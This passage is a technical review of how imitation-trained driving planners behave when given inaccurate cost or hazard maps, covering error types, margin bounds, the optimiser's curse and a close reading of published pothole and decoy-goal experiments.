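# Robustness of learned driving planners to cost and hazard maps unlike those in training

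## What a cost map is and how it can differ from training

A learned planner is a program trained on data, usually recordings of human driving, to output the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. Some learned planners also take a map of costs or hazards as input while the car is driving. The map might mark potholes, closed lanes, or the places where other vehicles will probably be in two seconds. Engineers value such a map because it can include information missing from the recordings. But the map can also be wrong, and a planner that works well with an accurate map may behave quite differently with an inaccurate one.

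A car is driving at 40 km/h on a two-lane street. It receives a grid of the ground around it, in which high numbers mark a pothole about 30 metres ahead, in the right half of the lane. The car can stay in the middle of its lane and take the jolt, or steer left round the pothole, close to the centre line, for a second or two. The grid favours steering round, but drivers in the training data nearly always kept to the middle of the lane, which favours staying. If the pothole is where the grid puts it, steering round is probably better. If it is really two metres further right, in the gutter, the car has moved towards oncoming traffic unnecessarily.

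A cost map is a grid that gives each cell of the ground around the car a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. It may have one layer per future moment, since a cell with a lorry in it now may be empty two seconds later. A trajectory is a list of future positions with a time for each. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, used 40 points a tenth of a second apart, covering four seconds of driving. The planner in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, by Zeng, Luo and colleagues, samples many trajectories. For each one, it looks up the cell under each point in the layer for that moment and adds up the numbers, then it picks the trajectory with the lowest total.

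A hazard map marks specific dangers such as potholes, floods or roadworks, either as a cost map or as a list of locations that a program converts into one. To mark each simulated pothole on a grid, Rhinehart and colleagues gave one cell a large cost, widened the mark by a third of a lane and blurred its edge. The pothole itself does not determine the width of the mark or the size of the cost, so two hazard maps can mark the same locations and still lead a planner to different trajectories.

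The supplied map is the map the planner receives while driving, whether or not it is right. The correct map is the one that matches the road at that moment. A simulator can produce the correct map exactly, but people can only approximate it on a real street.

The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each one occurs. Rhinehart and colleagues trained their planner on about 25 hours of a simulator's autopilot driving around one virtual town among 100 other vehicles, and this data included no pothole maps.

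### Where supplied maps come from

Many cost maps come from the car itself. *PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) decodes one from the planner's internal picture of the scene. The map has four layers: moving obstacles, off-road ground, stationary obstacles, and "drivability", where a high number is good. Because such a map shares its source with the rest of the planner, a pothole that the cameras miss is probably absent from both the map and everything else the planner uses.

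A stored road map comes from outside the car and can be months old. Zeng and colleagues drew one as a set of image layers showing features such as lanes, lane boundaries and stop signs. Operators can also change a stored map quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes how an empty Waymo robotaxi detected flood water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate, partly by changing their maps. The map changes limited the area of operation and may not have involved a cost grid, but they reached a fleet of 3,791 vehicles within a day.

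The U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) runs the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format meant to get roadwork data into vehicles for both automated systems and human drivers. According to the U.S. DOT Volpe Center, a successor standard came out in 2025, and Colorado, Massachusetts and Illinois already publish feeds in it. Driverless cars still have trouble with closed lanes. NHTSA (2026) lists a June recall of 3,871 Waymo systems because the software might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports another recall in November, covering 4,488 vehicles, after eleven closed-lane incidents in under six weeks, none with a collision. These recalls show why a planner might need a map of roadworks, but they are not evidence that a bad map caused the problems.

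Other vehicles can also supply the hazards on a map. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) announced that the company's cars had found about 500 potholes in five metropolitan areas, and that cities and users of the navigation app Waze would see them. Waze users can verify each report, which helps catch false entries. The announcement is about road repair and warnings to human drivers, so it shows how a shared pothole map can be made, but not whether any planner uses one.

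The last source is a human operator. Waymo (2024) describes remote staff who answer a car's request for context in an unclear situation, though the car also uses its own information and does not rely solely on the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. A car at 40 mph travels 2.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 4.5 metres in 250, and it travels further during the seconds a person needs to look and decide.

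### Three ways into the planner

The simplest arrangement leaves the trained planner unchanged and uses the map to adjust its scores. The planner scores each trajectory by its imitation prior, the probability that the expert driver would take it. The program then subtracts the trajectory's cost on the map, multiplied by a cost weight (λ), and searches for the trajectory with the highest total. Rhinehart and colleagues designed their planner to accept "a given map of potholes or a predicted cost map" in this way, with no retraining. For planners that choose from a fixed list of trajectories, Qiu and colleagues similarly sample the cost map along each candidate and adjust its score.

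A planner that never saw a cost map in training has no training maps for a new map to differ from, and it can subtract the costs in any grid. But it does have a training distribution of scenes, and a map can push the plan outside it. Rhinehart and colleagues warned that when a planner learns only which motions are possible and relies on the reward for good behaviour, the reward must not lead the model towards observations very different from those in its training. Their own planner also has an imitation prior to counter this, but a large enough cost outweighs the prior. If the car then crosses the centre line into oncoming traffic, the prior has to extrapolate to rate trajectories, because such scenes almost never appear in recordings of careful drivers.

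A cost map can also steer the generation of trajectories. A diffusion model, for instance, turns random noise into a trajectory through a series of small corrections, and guidance adds a push towards low cost at each one. The model learned to correct real trajectories with noise added. A strong push produces half-finished trajectories of a different kind, which the model then has to correct. So the half-finished trajectory differs from those in training, even if the finished one would look ordinary. This argument rests on how diffusion models work, not on a test with a damaged map.

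*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can be steered without diffusion. It samples 512 trajectories, groups them by manoeuvre and blends each group into one candidate. Before the blending, an outside signal, such as a red light reported by roadside radio, raises the cost of the offending trajectories. The signal applies to trajectories and moments instead of grid cells, but it works like a cost map. Applying it this early has a clear advantage over rescoring finished proposals. In one illustrated scene, every proposal from another planner, SparseDrive, entered the junction against the light, so rescoring could not select a lawful one. A false signal could presumably have just as much influence, eliminating a whole group of good trajectories before the final choice.

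In the remaining arrangement, the network takes the map as an input, alongside data from cameras or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and learns during training how to use it. Zeng and colleagues supply their stored road map this way. Qiu and colleagues offer this as an alternative use of their four-layer map, which their network reads through attention, a mechanism that lets each point of the draft trajectory draw on the relevant parts of the grid. The phrase "a map unlike those in training" has its plain meaning only in this arrangement, because the network is trained on a particular population of maps. A supplied map can fall outside that population if it has an odd pattern of hazards, an unfamiliar range of numbers or a shift relative to the camera view.

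What the network learned also depends on how accurate those training maps were. If the map always matched the road, training did not reward the network for checking it against the cameras. If the network trained on its own predicted map, its training included that map's usual errors but may not have included the errors found in a roadworks feed. Because there is no separate cost term, an engineer cannot reduce the map's influence by lowering λ.

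### Kinds of error

The pothole scene is enough to tell the main kinds of error apart.

- Random noise: the numbers in the cells are off by varying amounts, up in some places and down in others, so that clean road looks slightly rough and the pothole slightly patchy.
- Misplacement: the pothole is real but the map has it in the wrong spot. An error of one degree in the car's heading moves a mark 30 metres ahead by about half a metre sideways.
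- Wrong scale: the pattern is right and the numbers are too large or too small, so the pothole counts like a brick wall or like a manhole cover. Swapping the sign of a layer is an extreme case, and an easy slip where one layer out of four counts upwards for good road.
- Phantom hazard: the map marks a pothole that is not on the road.
- Omitted hazard: the pothole is on the road and not on the map.
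- Delay: the map was right when someone made it and reaches the planner late. If the road has changed in the meantime, it is a stale map, such as one that still shows a pothole after the city has filled it.
- Missing cells: part of the grid is empty, perhaps because a parked van blocked the sensor.
- Missing map: nothing arrives at all.

Some of these errors can produce others. If a pothole mark is displaced by more than its own width, the map shows a phantom hazard in one place and omits a real one in another. A delayed map centred on the car shows every mark too far ahead unless it is corrected for the distance driven since. Delay misplaces moving traffic even on a grid fixed to the road.

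A planner needs a rule for missing cells, and robot navigation, a neighbouring field that mostly uses hand-written planners, has had to make that rule explicit. ROS's *costmap_2d*, the documentation of a cost-map package for robots, distinguishes free, occupied and unknown space and lets the user decide how to treat unknown space. The planner code in ROS's *cost_interpreter.cpp* has a setting that treats unknown cells as lethal, expensive or free. A program that just sums numbers along a trajectory also applies such a rule, often by accident. If an empty cell holds a zero, an unknown stretch of road gets the same cost as one that someone has inspected and found sound.

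The robotics packages also show how ordinary settings can produce errors on the list. According to *Costmap 2D*, the current documentation for the newer navigation system Nav2, a later map layer may by default override the cost from an earlier one. This could erase a hazard that the earlier layer had right. ROS guards against delay by stopping the robot when its position data are older than a set tolerance; the documentation suggests that 0.2 seconds may be acceptable and 8 seconds is not. Stopping is reasonable for a warehouse robot but creates a new hazard on a motorway.

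### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores a plan against a recording of a real drive. The planner receives the sensor data from one moment of the drive and outputs a trajectory. The test measures how far that trajectory is from the human driver's, and often whether following it would have caused a collision. The plan does not affect how the recorded car moves. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car and the planner receives a new view from the new position, so its mistakes accumulate.

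When a phantom hazard in a bad map pushes the plan half a metre to the left, an open-loop test records only that deviation. A closed-loop test also measures what happens next, including whether the planner gets back to its lane from a position that was rare in training. Open-loop tests can also penalise a planner for responding correctly to a hazard that an experimenter adds to the map. If the human in the recording drove straight over the spot where a pothole was added, a planner that avoids it scores worse on distance from the recorded path than one that ignores the map.

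Papers on this topic often test planners with CARLA, nuPlan, NAVSIM or nuScenes. CARLA is a driving simulator with virtual towns and traffic, in which Rhinehart and colleagues ran closed-loop tests. nuPlan is a planning benchmark built on more than a thousand hours of recorded city driving, with open-loop and closed-loop tests. NAVSIM takes short real recordings, simulates the car along its planned trajectory for four seconds and scores the result on measures including collisions, progress and comfort. nuScenes is a set of 1,000 recorded scenes, which Abouelazm and colleagues use for open-loop tests of three-second plans.

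NAVSIM is closed-loop only in a loose sense, although Qiu and colleagues class it as a closed-loop benchmark. In its original form, the planner commits to one four-second trajectory and receives no new sensor data during that time, while other road users follow their recorded paths. NAVSIM can therefore show that a bad map led to a collision within those four seconds, but not that a planner moves further from situations like those in its training each time it replans.

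## How an error in the map changes the chosen trajectory

A planner that combines an imitation prior with a cost map picks the trajectory s with the lowest value of

−log q(s) + λC(s)

where q(s) is the imitation prior, C(s) is the sum of the map's costs at the trajectory's T points, and λ is the cost weight. A trajectory that drivers rarely take has a small q and therefore a large −log q, so both terms count against a trajectory. With λ at 1, this is the rule that Rhinehart and colleagues published, with the map term written as an energy-based likelihood.

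The planner's choice depends only on differences in score between trajectories. Rhinehart and colleagues logged about 8,000 rounds of planning towards waypoints in CARLA. For the chosen plans, the prior's term, log q, averaged about 104, and the term for reaching a waypoint averaged −4. The prior's influence depends on how far log q falls when the car leaves the middle of its lane, not on the ratio of these averages. If every sensible trajectory has a log q of around 104, that amount cancels when the trajectories are compared.

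### The pothole in numbers

In the pothole scene, suppose −log q is 2 for staying in the lane and 4 for swerving, because drivers swerve less often. The pothole adds a cost of 3 to staying in the lane. With λ = 1, staying in the lane totals 5 and swerving totals 4, so the car swerves. The margin, the difference between the lowest total and the next lowest, is 1. These numbers are invented, so the conclusions are arithmetic, not driving test results.

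Now suppose the supplied map puts the pothole in the right place but gives it a cost of 1.5, half the proper value. Keeping to the lane then has a total cost of 3.5, so the car stays in its lane and hits the pothole.

The decision switches where 2 + λx = 4, with x as the cost on the map. That gives x = 2/λ.

| Cost weight λ | Car swerves if the map cost exceeds | Map cost 3 | Map cost 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
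| 0.5 | 4 | keeps lane | keeps lane |
| 1 | 2 | swerves | keeps lane |
| 2 | 1 | swerves | swerves |

When λ is doubled from 1 to 2, the car still swerves around a pothole even if the map understates its cost by almost two thirds. But the car now also moves towards the centre line to avoid a phantom hazard with a cost of 1.5, which it would have ignored at λ = 1. No value of λ produces the right response to both, because the planner receives the same cost for the real pothole and the phantom hazard.

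The worse mistake is the one with the higher regret. Regret is the total for the trajectory the planner chose minus the total for the one it would have chosen with the correct map, both scored on the correct map. At λ = 1, hitting the real pothole totals 5 and swerving would have totalled 4, so the regret is 1. Swerving round a phantom pothole totals 4 and staying on course would have totalled 2, so the regret is 2. With these numbers, swerving at a mark of 1.5 has the lower expected regret only if more than two thirds of such marks are real. To choose λ well, an engineer therefore needs to know how often the map's weaker marks are real.

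In published systems, people have set this balance by hand. When Rhinehart and colleagues deliberately gave their planner waypoints on the wrong side of the road, they raised the variance it assumed for the waypoints until the prior could outweigh them. This works like lowering λ, though the damaged input was a list of goals instead of a cost map. It depended on the experimenters knowing that the waypoints were wrong. Their simulated potholes had a cost of 1,000 before blurring. Halving that cost would probably not have stopped the car from swerving, and a phantom pothole with a tenth of the cost might well have been enough to move it.

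In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a risk term in closed loop in CARLA. Their planner predicts the outcome of each candidate manoeuvre and subtracts a penalty equal to 50 times the predicted probability of a collision, averaged over the next 1.6 seconds. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 50 reduced collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km and raised the driving score from 0.62 to 0.70. The planner used its own risk predictions with no errors added, so the test measured the benefit of a large weight but not the harm it does when the predictions are false. An average probability can't exceed 1, so a false alarm can lower a candidate's score by at most 50 points, about the whole predicted return of a good candidate.

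### Equal offsets and changes of scale

If a fault adds 0.2 to every cell, the map cost of every 40-point trajectory rises by 8 and their ranking does not change. In their analysis of robot planners in *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note the general rule that an error shared by all candidates does not change which one is chosen.

Halving every cell, by contrast, lowers the pothole's cost by 1.5 and leaves clean road at zero, while −log q stays the same for every trajectory. This has the same effect as halving λ, so a map with the wrong scale is equivalent to a correct map with the wrong cost weight. *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (Gould, Fernando et al., 2016) shows that a smooth, steadily increasing transformation of a whole objective leaves its best point unchanged. A scale error in the map transforms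 only the map cost and not −log q, so it can change which trajectory is best. A planner with no separate prior, which picks the trajectory with the lowest total map cost, would choose the same trajectory if the whole map were rescaled, but might not if only one of the four layers were.

Adding the same offset to every cell of the map leaves the chosen trajectory unchanged only if every trajectory has the same number of points and the map covers all of them. If a trajectory runs off the grid and the program counts the missing cells as zero, the offset applies only to points on the grid, so a positive offset penalises trajectories that stay on it more than those that leave.

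A constant offset in the map leaves the differences between trajectories' penalties unchanged only if the planner also adds the costs linearly. Qiu and colleagues average the map's values along each trajectory to get a number c, then add λ log(1 − σ(c)) to the trajectory's score, where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For trajectories with c = 0 and c = 1, the penalties at λ = 1 are 0.69 and 1.31, a difference of 0.62. If an offset lowers both values of c by 3, the penalties become 0.05 and 0.13, a difference of only 0.08, so the map has little influence on which trajectory is chosen. These figures follow from the published formula; the paper does not test a shifted map.

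### How much error the margin can absorb

If no cell on the supplied map is wrong by more than ε, the map cost of a trajectory with T points is wrong by at most Tε, and its total by at most λTε. The worst combination of errors raises the best trajectory's total by λTε and lowers the next best's by the same amount, so the choice cannot change if the margin between them exceeds 2λTε. With T = 40, ε = 0.05 and λ = 1, the margin must exceed 4 to guarantee this.

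*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives the same result for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A score error of size Λ can change which action scores highest only if the top action leads the second-best by at most 2Λ. The version for cost maps replaces Λ with λTε, a substitution supported only by deduction.

The bound also applies to the margin on the supplied map, which is the only map a car has while driving. If that margin exceeds 2λTε, the planner would have chosen the same trajectory on the correct map. However, ε is hard to know. A single omitted pothole makes ε at least as large as the highest cost that the pothole's cells should have had.

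The pothole scene has a margin of 1, well short of 4, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the choice stays the same. A change may still be unlikely, because the errors reach the bound only if they all have their full size and point upwards along one trajectory and downwards along the other. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum over 40 points has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the difference between the sums for two trajectories that share no cells has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the errors are also normally distributed, they would change the choice about 1.3% of the time at a margin of 1.

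Cells that both trajectories cross at the same moment contribute nothing to the difference. If the swerving and lane-keeping trajectories differ for only a second and a half, which is 15 of the 40 points, the bound falls from 4 to 1.5.

The largest error in any cell is a poor measure of misplacement. At 40 km/h, points a tenth of a second apart are 1.1 metres apart on the road, so the pothole's cost of 3 might come from three points with a cost of 1 each. Moving the mark sideways by its own width makes some cells wrong by 1 and raises the bound to 80, which is too loose to be useful, although the total for keeping to the lane changes by only 3. A blurred edge helps with small displacements. If the cost falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a metre, moving the mark by 10 cm changes no cell by more than 0.1.

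A planner with hundreds of candidate trajectories usually has several nearly identical ones at the top. The margin between them is close to zero, so a tiny map error can swap one for another, but this hardly matters. The bound is therefore more useful when applied to manoeuvres. If every swerving trajectory has a total cost at least 2λTε higher than the best lane-keeping one, no error within ε can make the car swerve.

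Qu and colleagues report scores for one decision by their planner, where a higher score is better. The car was approaching another vehicle at 8.7 m/s. The planner chose to brake, and that plan scored 48.5. The plan from its imitation prior scored 45.4, and the actions of the recorded driver, who hit the vehicle, scored 38.2. With the risk weight of 50, falsely adding about 0.06 to the braking plan's average collision probability would lower its score to that of the prior's plan, and adding about 0.21 would lower it to that of the driver's actions. Another of the planner's 270 candidates may have scored closer to the braking plan, in which case a smaller error could have changed the choice.

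They also prove that regret cannot exceed the difference between the errors at two candidates, the best and the chosen one. Much of a map can therefore be wrong without affecting the choice, but an error in three cells under the best trajectory can change it.

A small margin between trajectories makes a wrong choice more likely but less harmful, as *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out for reinforcement learning. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that noise does the most harm when the margin is about the size of the noise. For two trajectories and a normally distributed error in the difference between them, the expected regret peaks at about 0.17 of the error's standard deviation, when the margin is about 0.75 of a standard deviation. When the margin is a tenth of a standard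 deviation, the planner picks the wrong trajectory 46% of the time but loses very little. A count of changed choices can therefore be high in scenes where the choice barely matters.

### Small movements of a continuous plan

Some planners adjust the whole trajectory step by step instead of choosing from a list, and a small map error then usually moves the plan a little. At the best plan, the slope of the total objective is zero. Let δC be the error in the trajectory's summed map cost. It adds a slope of λ∇δC, and the plan moves until the curvature of the objective balances this. To first order,

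shift = −λH⁻¹∇δC

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total objective. Gould and colleagues derive the general formula for how a minimum moves with a parameter. The version here takes the strength of the map error as that parameter.

The car's sideways position in the lane illustrates the effect of H. If the prior is a bell curve around the middle of the lane with standard deviation w, and the correct map is flat nearby, then the curvature is 1/w² and the plan shifts by λw² times the slope of the error. With λ = 1 and a slope of one cost point per metre, the plan moves by 1 cm if drivers in the training data kept within about 10 cm of the middle (w = 0.1 metres), and by 25 cm if they were spread over half a metre (w = 0.5 metres). The plan therefore moves most where neighbouring positions are almost equally likely under the prior, and there a gentle false slope on the map largely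 determines where the car drives.

The 25 cm shift raises the total on the correct map by only 0.125. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows more generally that the loss from optimising an estimated objective is at most twice the estimation error. But both figures count only what the objective contains. If neither the prior nor the map reflects an approaching lorry, a 25 cm shift scores the same in either direction.

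The map's shape also contributes to H. Near the top of a blurred pothole mark, the cost curves downwards, which cancels part of the prior's curvature and makes the plan more sensitive. When the total curvature reaches zero, the formula fails and the plan can slide off to one side of the mark. Gould and colleagues warn that their derivative describes only the local movement of each solution, and that care is needed when a program jumps between several solutions. The formula can therefore estimate how far a lane-keeping plan drifts within the lane, but predicting a switch from lane-keeping to swerving requires the margin.

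Research on evaluating a car's perception also shows that a first-order estimate can be badly wrong for a large error. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, use the slope of a planning cost to estimate which road users' predicted positions matter most to the plan. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) responds with a pair of cases in which this slope-based score, a first-order estimate, is higher for the error that changes the planning cost less. Those errors were in the positions of objects, but a phantom pothole on a cost map is also a large error, so the same problem could arise there.

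### The optimiser's curse

The error in a trajectory's estimated cost also depends on whether the planner chose that trajectory, which we have not considered so far. When a planner compares many noisy costs and takes the lowest, it tends to pick a trajectory whose estimated cost is too low by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis.

If a planner chooses among 256 equally good candidates, the number of fixed trajectories that Qiu and colleagues score, and their cost errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen trajectory's estimated cost is too low by about 2.8 standard deviations (σ) on average. The figure is 0.85σ with three candidates and about 3.0σ with 512, so most of the effect is already present with a modest number of candidates. Jia and colleagues approximate it as σ√(2 log N) for N candidates, which gives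 a slightly high 3.3σ for 256. If each cell has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and each trajectory has 40 points, the chosen trajectory's map cost is about 0.9 too low, nearly a third of the pothole's cost.

If the candidate trajectories are equally good, choosing the one with the most favorable error does no harm in itself. It becomes a problem when the planner also uses the winning cost to decide something else, such as whether the road is clear enough to keep its speed, or when the candidates differ and a bad one has a large enough error to win. Qu and colleagues prove that if the errors average zero at every candidate, the expected overrating of the chosen one is at least as large as the expected regret. Smith and Winkler's calculations show that this overrating shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, and the pattern remained after they corrected their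 figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007). An imitation prior should therefore help, because it spreads the total costs and leaves fewer trajectories close enough to win through error alone.

The evidence that this matters in practice comes from robots. *Fewer Steps, Better Plans* (2026) reports that when a navigation planner scores 120 candidates from one noisy prediction each and keeps the three with the lowest predicted cost, it favours candidates whose noise happened to lower their score. This bias grows as the noise increases relative to the real differences between candidates. Jia and colleagues quadrupled the search on 112 simulated robot-arm tasks whose predicted costs were unreliable. The predicted cost fell on 108 tasks, but the number solved went from 45 to 43 with one prediction model and from 27 to 34 with another, a rise that could be due to chance. In a task where a robot pushes a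 block, they also deliberately degraded the predictors by storing their numbers with fewer bits. One planner went from 86 successes in 96 attempts at full precision to 57 at six bits and 6 at four. The other still had 86 at five bits, then fell to 67 at four and 1 at three. Neither test used a car or a cost map, but the second planner's results are consistent with its margins absorbing the errors up to a point.

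Errors on a real map are rarely independent, which reduces how much the winning trajectory's cost is underestimated. Any error that all candidates share cancels when their costs are compared. If every pair of candidates has errors with a correlation of 0.9, the winner's cost is too low by about 0.9 standard deviations, instead of 2.8 with independent errors. Groups of similar candidates also share errors, since trajectories that swerve left, for example, cross much the same cells. If 256 trajectories amount to three manoeuvres, and errors are nearly identical within each, the winner's cost is too low by close to 0.85 standard deviations, the value for three candidates.

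Correlation along a single trajectory has the opposite effect, because errors in neighbouring cells then add up instead of cancelling. Forty independent errors of 0.05 give a standard deviation of 0.32, but forty identical ones give one of 2. If an error of that size lowers the cost of the lane-keeping trajectory alone, it overturns the margin of 1 and sends the car into the pothole.

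## Imitation-trained planners given a hazard map at run time

Rhinehart and colleagues tested their deep imitative model, a planner that adds a map's cost to an imitation prior, in closed loop. They gave it a pothole map in CARLA and, in separate runs, misleading goals. They did not give it a misleading map, so any conclusion about bad maps has to come from the planner's design and from comparing goals with costs.

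### How the planner scores a trajectory

A deep imitative model builds a trajectory one point at a time. It starts from where the car would be if it kept its present velocity, then adds a correction and some random variation:

s_t = 2s_{t−1} − s_{t−2} + m_t + σ_t z_t

Here s_t is the position at step t and z_t is a pair of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A neural network computes the correction m_t and the spread σ_t from the trajectory so far, the last two seconds of driving, a 200-by-200-cell lidar grid and the traffic light's state. At a junction, some draws of z produce a left turn and others a right turn.

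The equation also works backwards. For any trajectory, the program can solve for the z values that would have produced it, and so calculate its density under the model:

log q(s) = Σ log N(s_t; μ_t, σ_tσ_tᵀ)

where N is the normal density and μ_t is everything in the first equation except the random part. During training, the network adjusts itself to make log q as high as possible for the trajectories in 60,701 recorded scenes. A model that can only generate samples could not score a detour that a map favours.

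Log q can be above zero because q is a probability density. The average of 104 for chosen plans is 2.6 per point, which corresponds to a spread of about 11 cm in each direction per step if the plans stay near the model's peak. A car can move a metre sideways in 1.5 seconds by departing from constant velocity by less than 2 cm at each step. If the model predicted a straight path, this swerve would lower log q by only about 0.2 in total. The real penalty is probably higher, because the model also learns that drivers return to the middle of the lane. But this rough estimate suggests that the prior's penalty for swerving is small compared with a pothole cost of 1,000.

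### From goals to costs

The planner looks for the trajectory that is most probable given a goal G. By Bayes' rule, that probability is q(s) × p(G | s) / p(G). The last term is the same for every trajectory, so the planner maximises

log q(s) + log p(G | s)

The user writes the second term, the goal likelihood, after training. It can be a hard condition, with a likelihood of zero unless the trajectory ends at a listed point, on a line or inside a polygon. It can also be soft, such as a bell curve around a waypoint with a chosen tolerance, or an average of several bell curves when reaching any one of several waypoints is enough. Rhinehart and colleagues found that the car stayed in its lane even when the polygon was wider than the lane, because the prior determined what the goal did not specify. The prior can outweigh a soft goal but cannot override a hard one, even if that goal is unusual.

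Costs enter through an imaginary observation that the trajectory is a good one. The user sets the likelihood of this observation proportional to the product of exp(−c(s_t)) over all points on the trajectory, where c(s_t) is the map's cost at position s_t. The logarithm of this energy-based likelihood is −Σ c(s_t), up to a constant. Any function of position can serve as c. The formula does not account for the chance that the map is wrong.

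The program searches for the best trajectory by drawing random z values, converting them to a trajectory and calculating how a small change in each z would alter the total score. It then adjusts all the values to raise the score, and repeats these steps until the score stops rising. Rhinehart and colleagues expected this search to behave better numerically than one over positions, though they did not formally compare the two. The search over z follows the slope of the cost map, so a mark affects a trajectory only if the trajectory reaches the mark's blurred edge. The search can also stop at a good version of one manoeuvre when another manoeuvre would score higher.

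An earlier version of the paper shows that the prior helps keep the car in the correct lane. In the training town, a planner that modelled only which motions were possible reached all ten goals but spent 9.3% of the time in the wrong lane. The deep imitative model also reached all ten and spent no time in the wrong lane.

### The pothole test

For the pothole test, Rhinehart and colleagues compared the planner with and without the map, running ten episodes in the town where they had collected the training data and ten in a new town. The two versions of the paper give the same pothole counts but different success rates for the runs without the map.

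| Town | Pothole map | Success, final version | Success, earlier version | Potholes hit | Time in wrong lane, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | no | 100% | 9 of 10 | 177 of 230 | 0.06% |
| Training | yes | 90% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 230 | 1.53% |
| New | no | 100% | 8 of 10 | 82 of 154 | 1.03% |
| New | yes | 70% | 7 of 10 | 35 of 154 | 1.53% |

The map changed where the car drove, reducing hits by 94% in the training town and by 57% in the new one. The map was equally accurate in both towns, so map error cannot explain the difference. The prior or the search may have worked less well on unfamiliar roads, in which case a planner's response to a hazard map depends on the road as well as on the map.

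The map's effect on success is much less certain. Compared with the final version's baseline, the planner with the map succeeded in one fewer episode in the training town and three fewer in the new town. Compared with the earlier baseline, it succeeded in the same number in the training town and one fewer in the new town. Even the drop from ten successes to seven could be chance. If three failures were distributed at random among twenty episodes, all three would be in the ten with the map about one time in ten.

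The car avoided the potholes by moving left. According to the earlier version, it drove closer to the centre line and occasionally entered the opposite lane. In the training town, it spent 1.53% of its time in the wrong lane with the map, or 55 seconds per hour of driving, compared with 2 seconds without it. The map therefore reduced the risk to the car's wheels but increased the risk from traffic, which a pothole count does not measure.

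The test probably could not record the second half. The earlier version's experiments had no other vehicles or pedestrians, and the identical pothole counts suggest that the final version reports the same runs. If so, the car crossed into an empty lane each time, and the failures in the table were not head-on collisions. The training recordings included traffic, so the prior may have learned something about oncoming cars, but these runs would not show whether that was enough to prevent a swerve.

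The program also placed the potholes very uniformly. Each was on the right side of the lane, about 15 metres before a waypoint, with a standard deviation of a metre along the road and only 10 cm across it. The video on the Rhinehart and colleagues project page uses waypoints 25 metres apart, which would put a pothole roughly every 25 metres. Because every pothole was on the right, the slope of the map always pushed the car left. The test did not include a pothole in the left half of the lane, or a row of them across the road that would have made braking the better response.

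Rhinehart and colleagues added potholes to the cost map but left the road itself smooth, and counted a hit when the car drove over a marked spot. The map could not be wrong, because the potholes existed only on it. For the same reason, the runs also show how the planner responds to phantom hazards. It could not tell these marks from real potholes, and in the training town it drove around 220 of 230 of them. If a faulty feed had produced the same map, the car would have taken the same path and spent the same 1.53% of its time in the wrong lane, with no benefit. A real pothole might show up in the lidar data, while a phantom would not, but the planner had not been trained to link such a signal to the map.

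### Misleading goals

The planner coped better with bad goals. In one test, Rhinehart and colleagues raised the goal tolerance by hand and put every waypoint on the wrong side of the road. The car completed all ten episodes in the training town, where it spent 0.34% of its time in the wrong lane, and seven of ten in the new town, where it spent 3.16%. In the new town, then, the bad goals pulled it into the wrong lane more often than usual.

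In another test, half the waypoints were decoys, which were copies of the good ones shifted at random with a standard deviation of 8 metres. In the paper's final version, the success rates are 70% in the training town and 50% in the new one. In the earlier version, they are 40% and 50%, with ten trials in each town.

The earlier version also reports how often the planner replanned. In the training town, successful episodes took an average of 158 planning rounds and failed ones 38. This works out to about one failure per 143 rounds there and one per 110 in the new town. The planner ignored the decoys in the great majority of rounds, but about half the episodes failed because one bad choice was enough to end an episode.

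Rhinehart and colleagues also used the score to detect bad goals. They set a threshold one standard deviation below the average score for plans to places the expert had reached, then tested it on 1,650 new scenes. It flagged 97.5% of the goals they had moved 2.5 metres off the road, but also 10.6% of the places the expert went and 26.2% of ordinary route waypoints 20 metres ahead. With equal numbers of off-road goals and expert destinations, 90.2% of alarms were correct. If only one goal in a hundred were off-road, about one alarm in twelve would be correct at the same rates.

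### Why tolerance of bad goals does not carry over to costs

The formulas suggest that the planner's tolerance of bad goals does not extend to bad costs. When several waypoints are available, the goal likelihood is an average of bell curves, one centred on each waypoint, so a plan only has to end near one waypoint. Adding enough distant decoys to double the number of waypoints halves the likelihood of every plan that reaches a good one. This subtracts 0.69 from each of those plans' scores and leaves their order unchanged, so the planner can ignore the decoys.

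Map costs instead add up, so a phantom hazard across the car's lane directly lowers the score of the correct trajectory, and the planner has no second, accurate map to use. The wrong-side test is a closer match because it had no good waypoints either, but the experimenters had weakened the goal term for it in advance.

How well the prior guards against map errors also depends on how unusual the resulting path would be. No driver in the training data headed for a point 2.5 metres off the road, so the prior easily rules that out. But drivers do move half a metre left within a lane, slow down, or pass a parked van, and a detour around a nonexistent pothole can look just like that. The decoy test shows the same weakness. Rhinehart and colleagues report that decoys misled the planner when they fell on a valid road leading off the route at a junction. The prior could not rule these out because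 a driver might well have gone that way.

Omitting a hazard from the map causes a planning error even more easily. When the map leaves out a real pothole, the planner drives straight on in the middle of its lane, the trajectory the prior already favours.

### When the prior is wrong too

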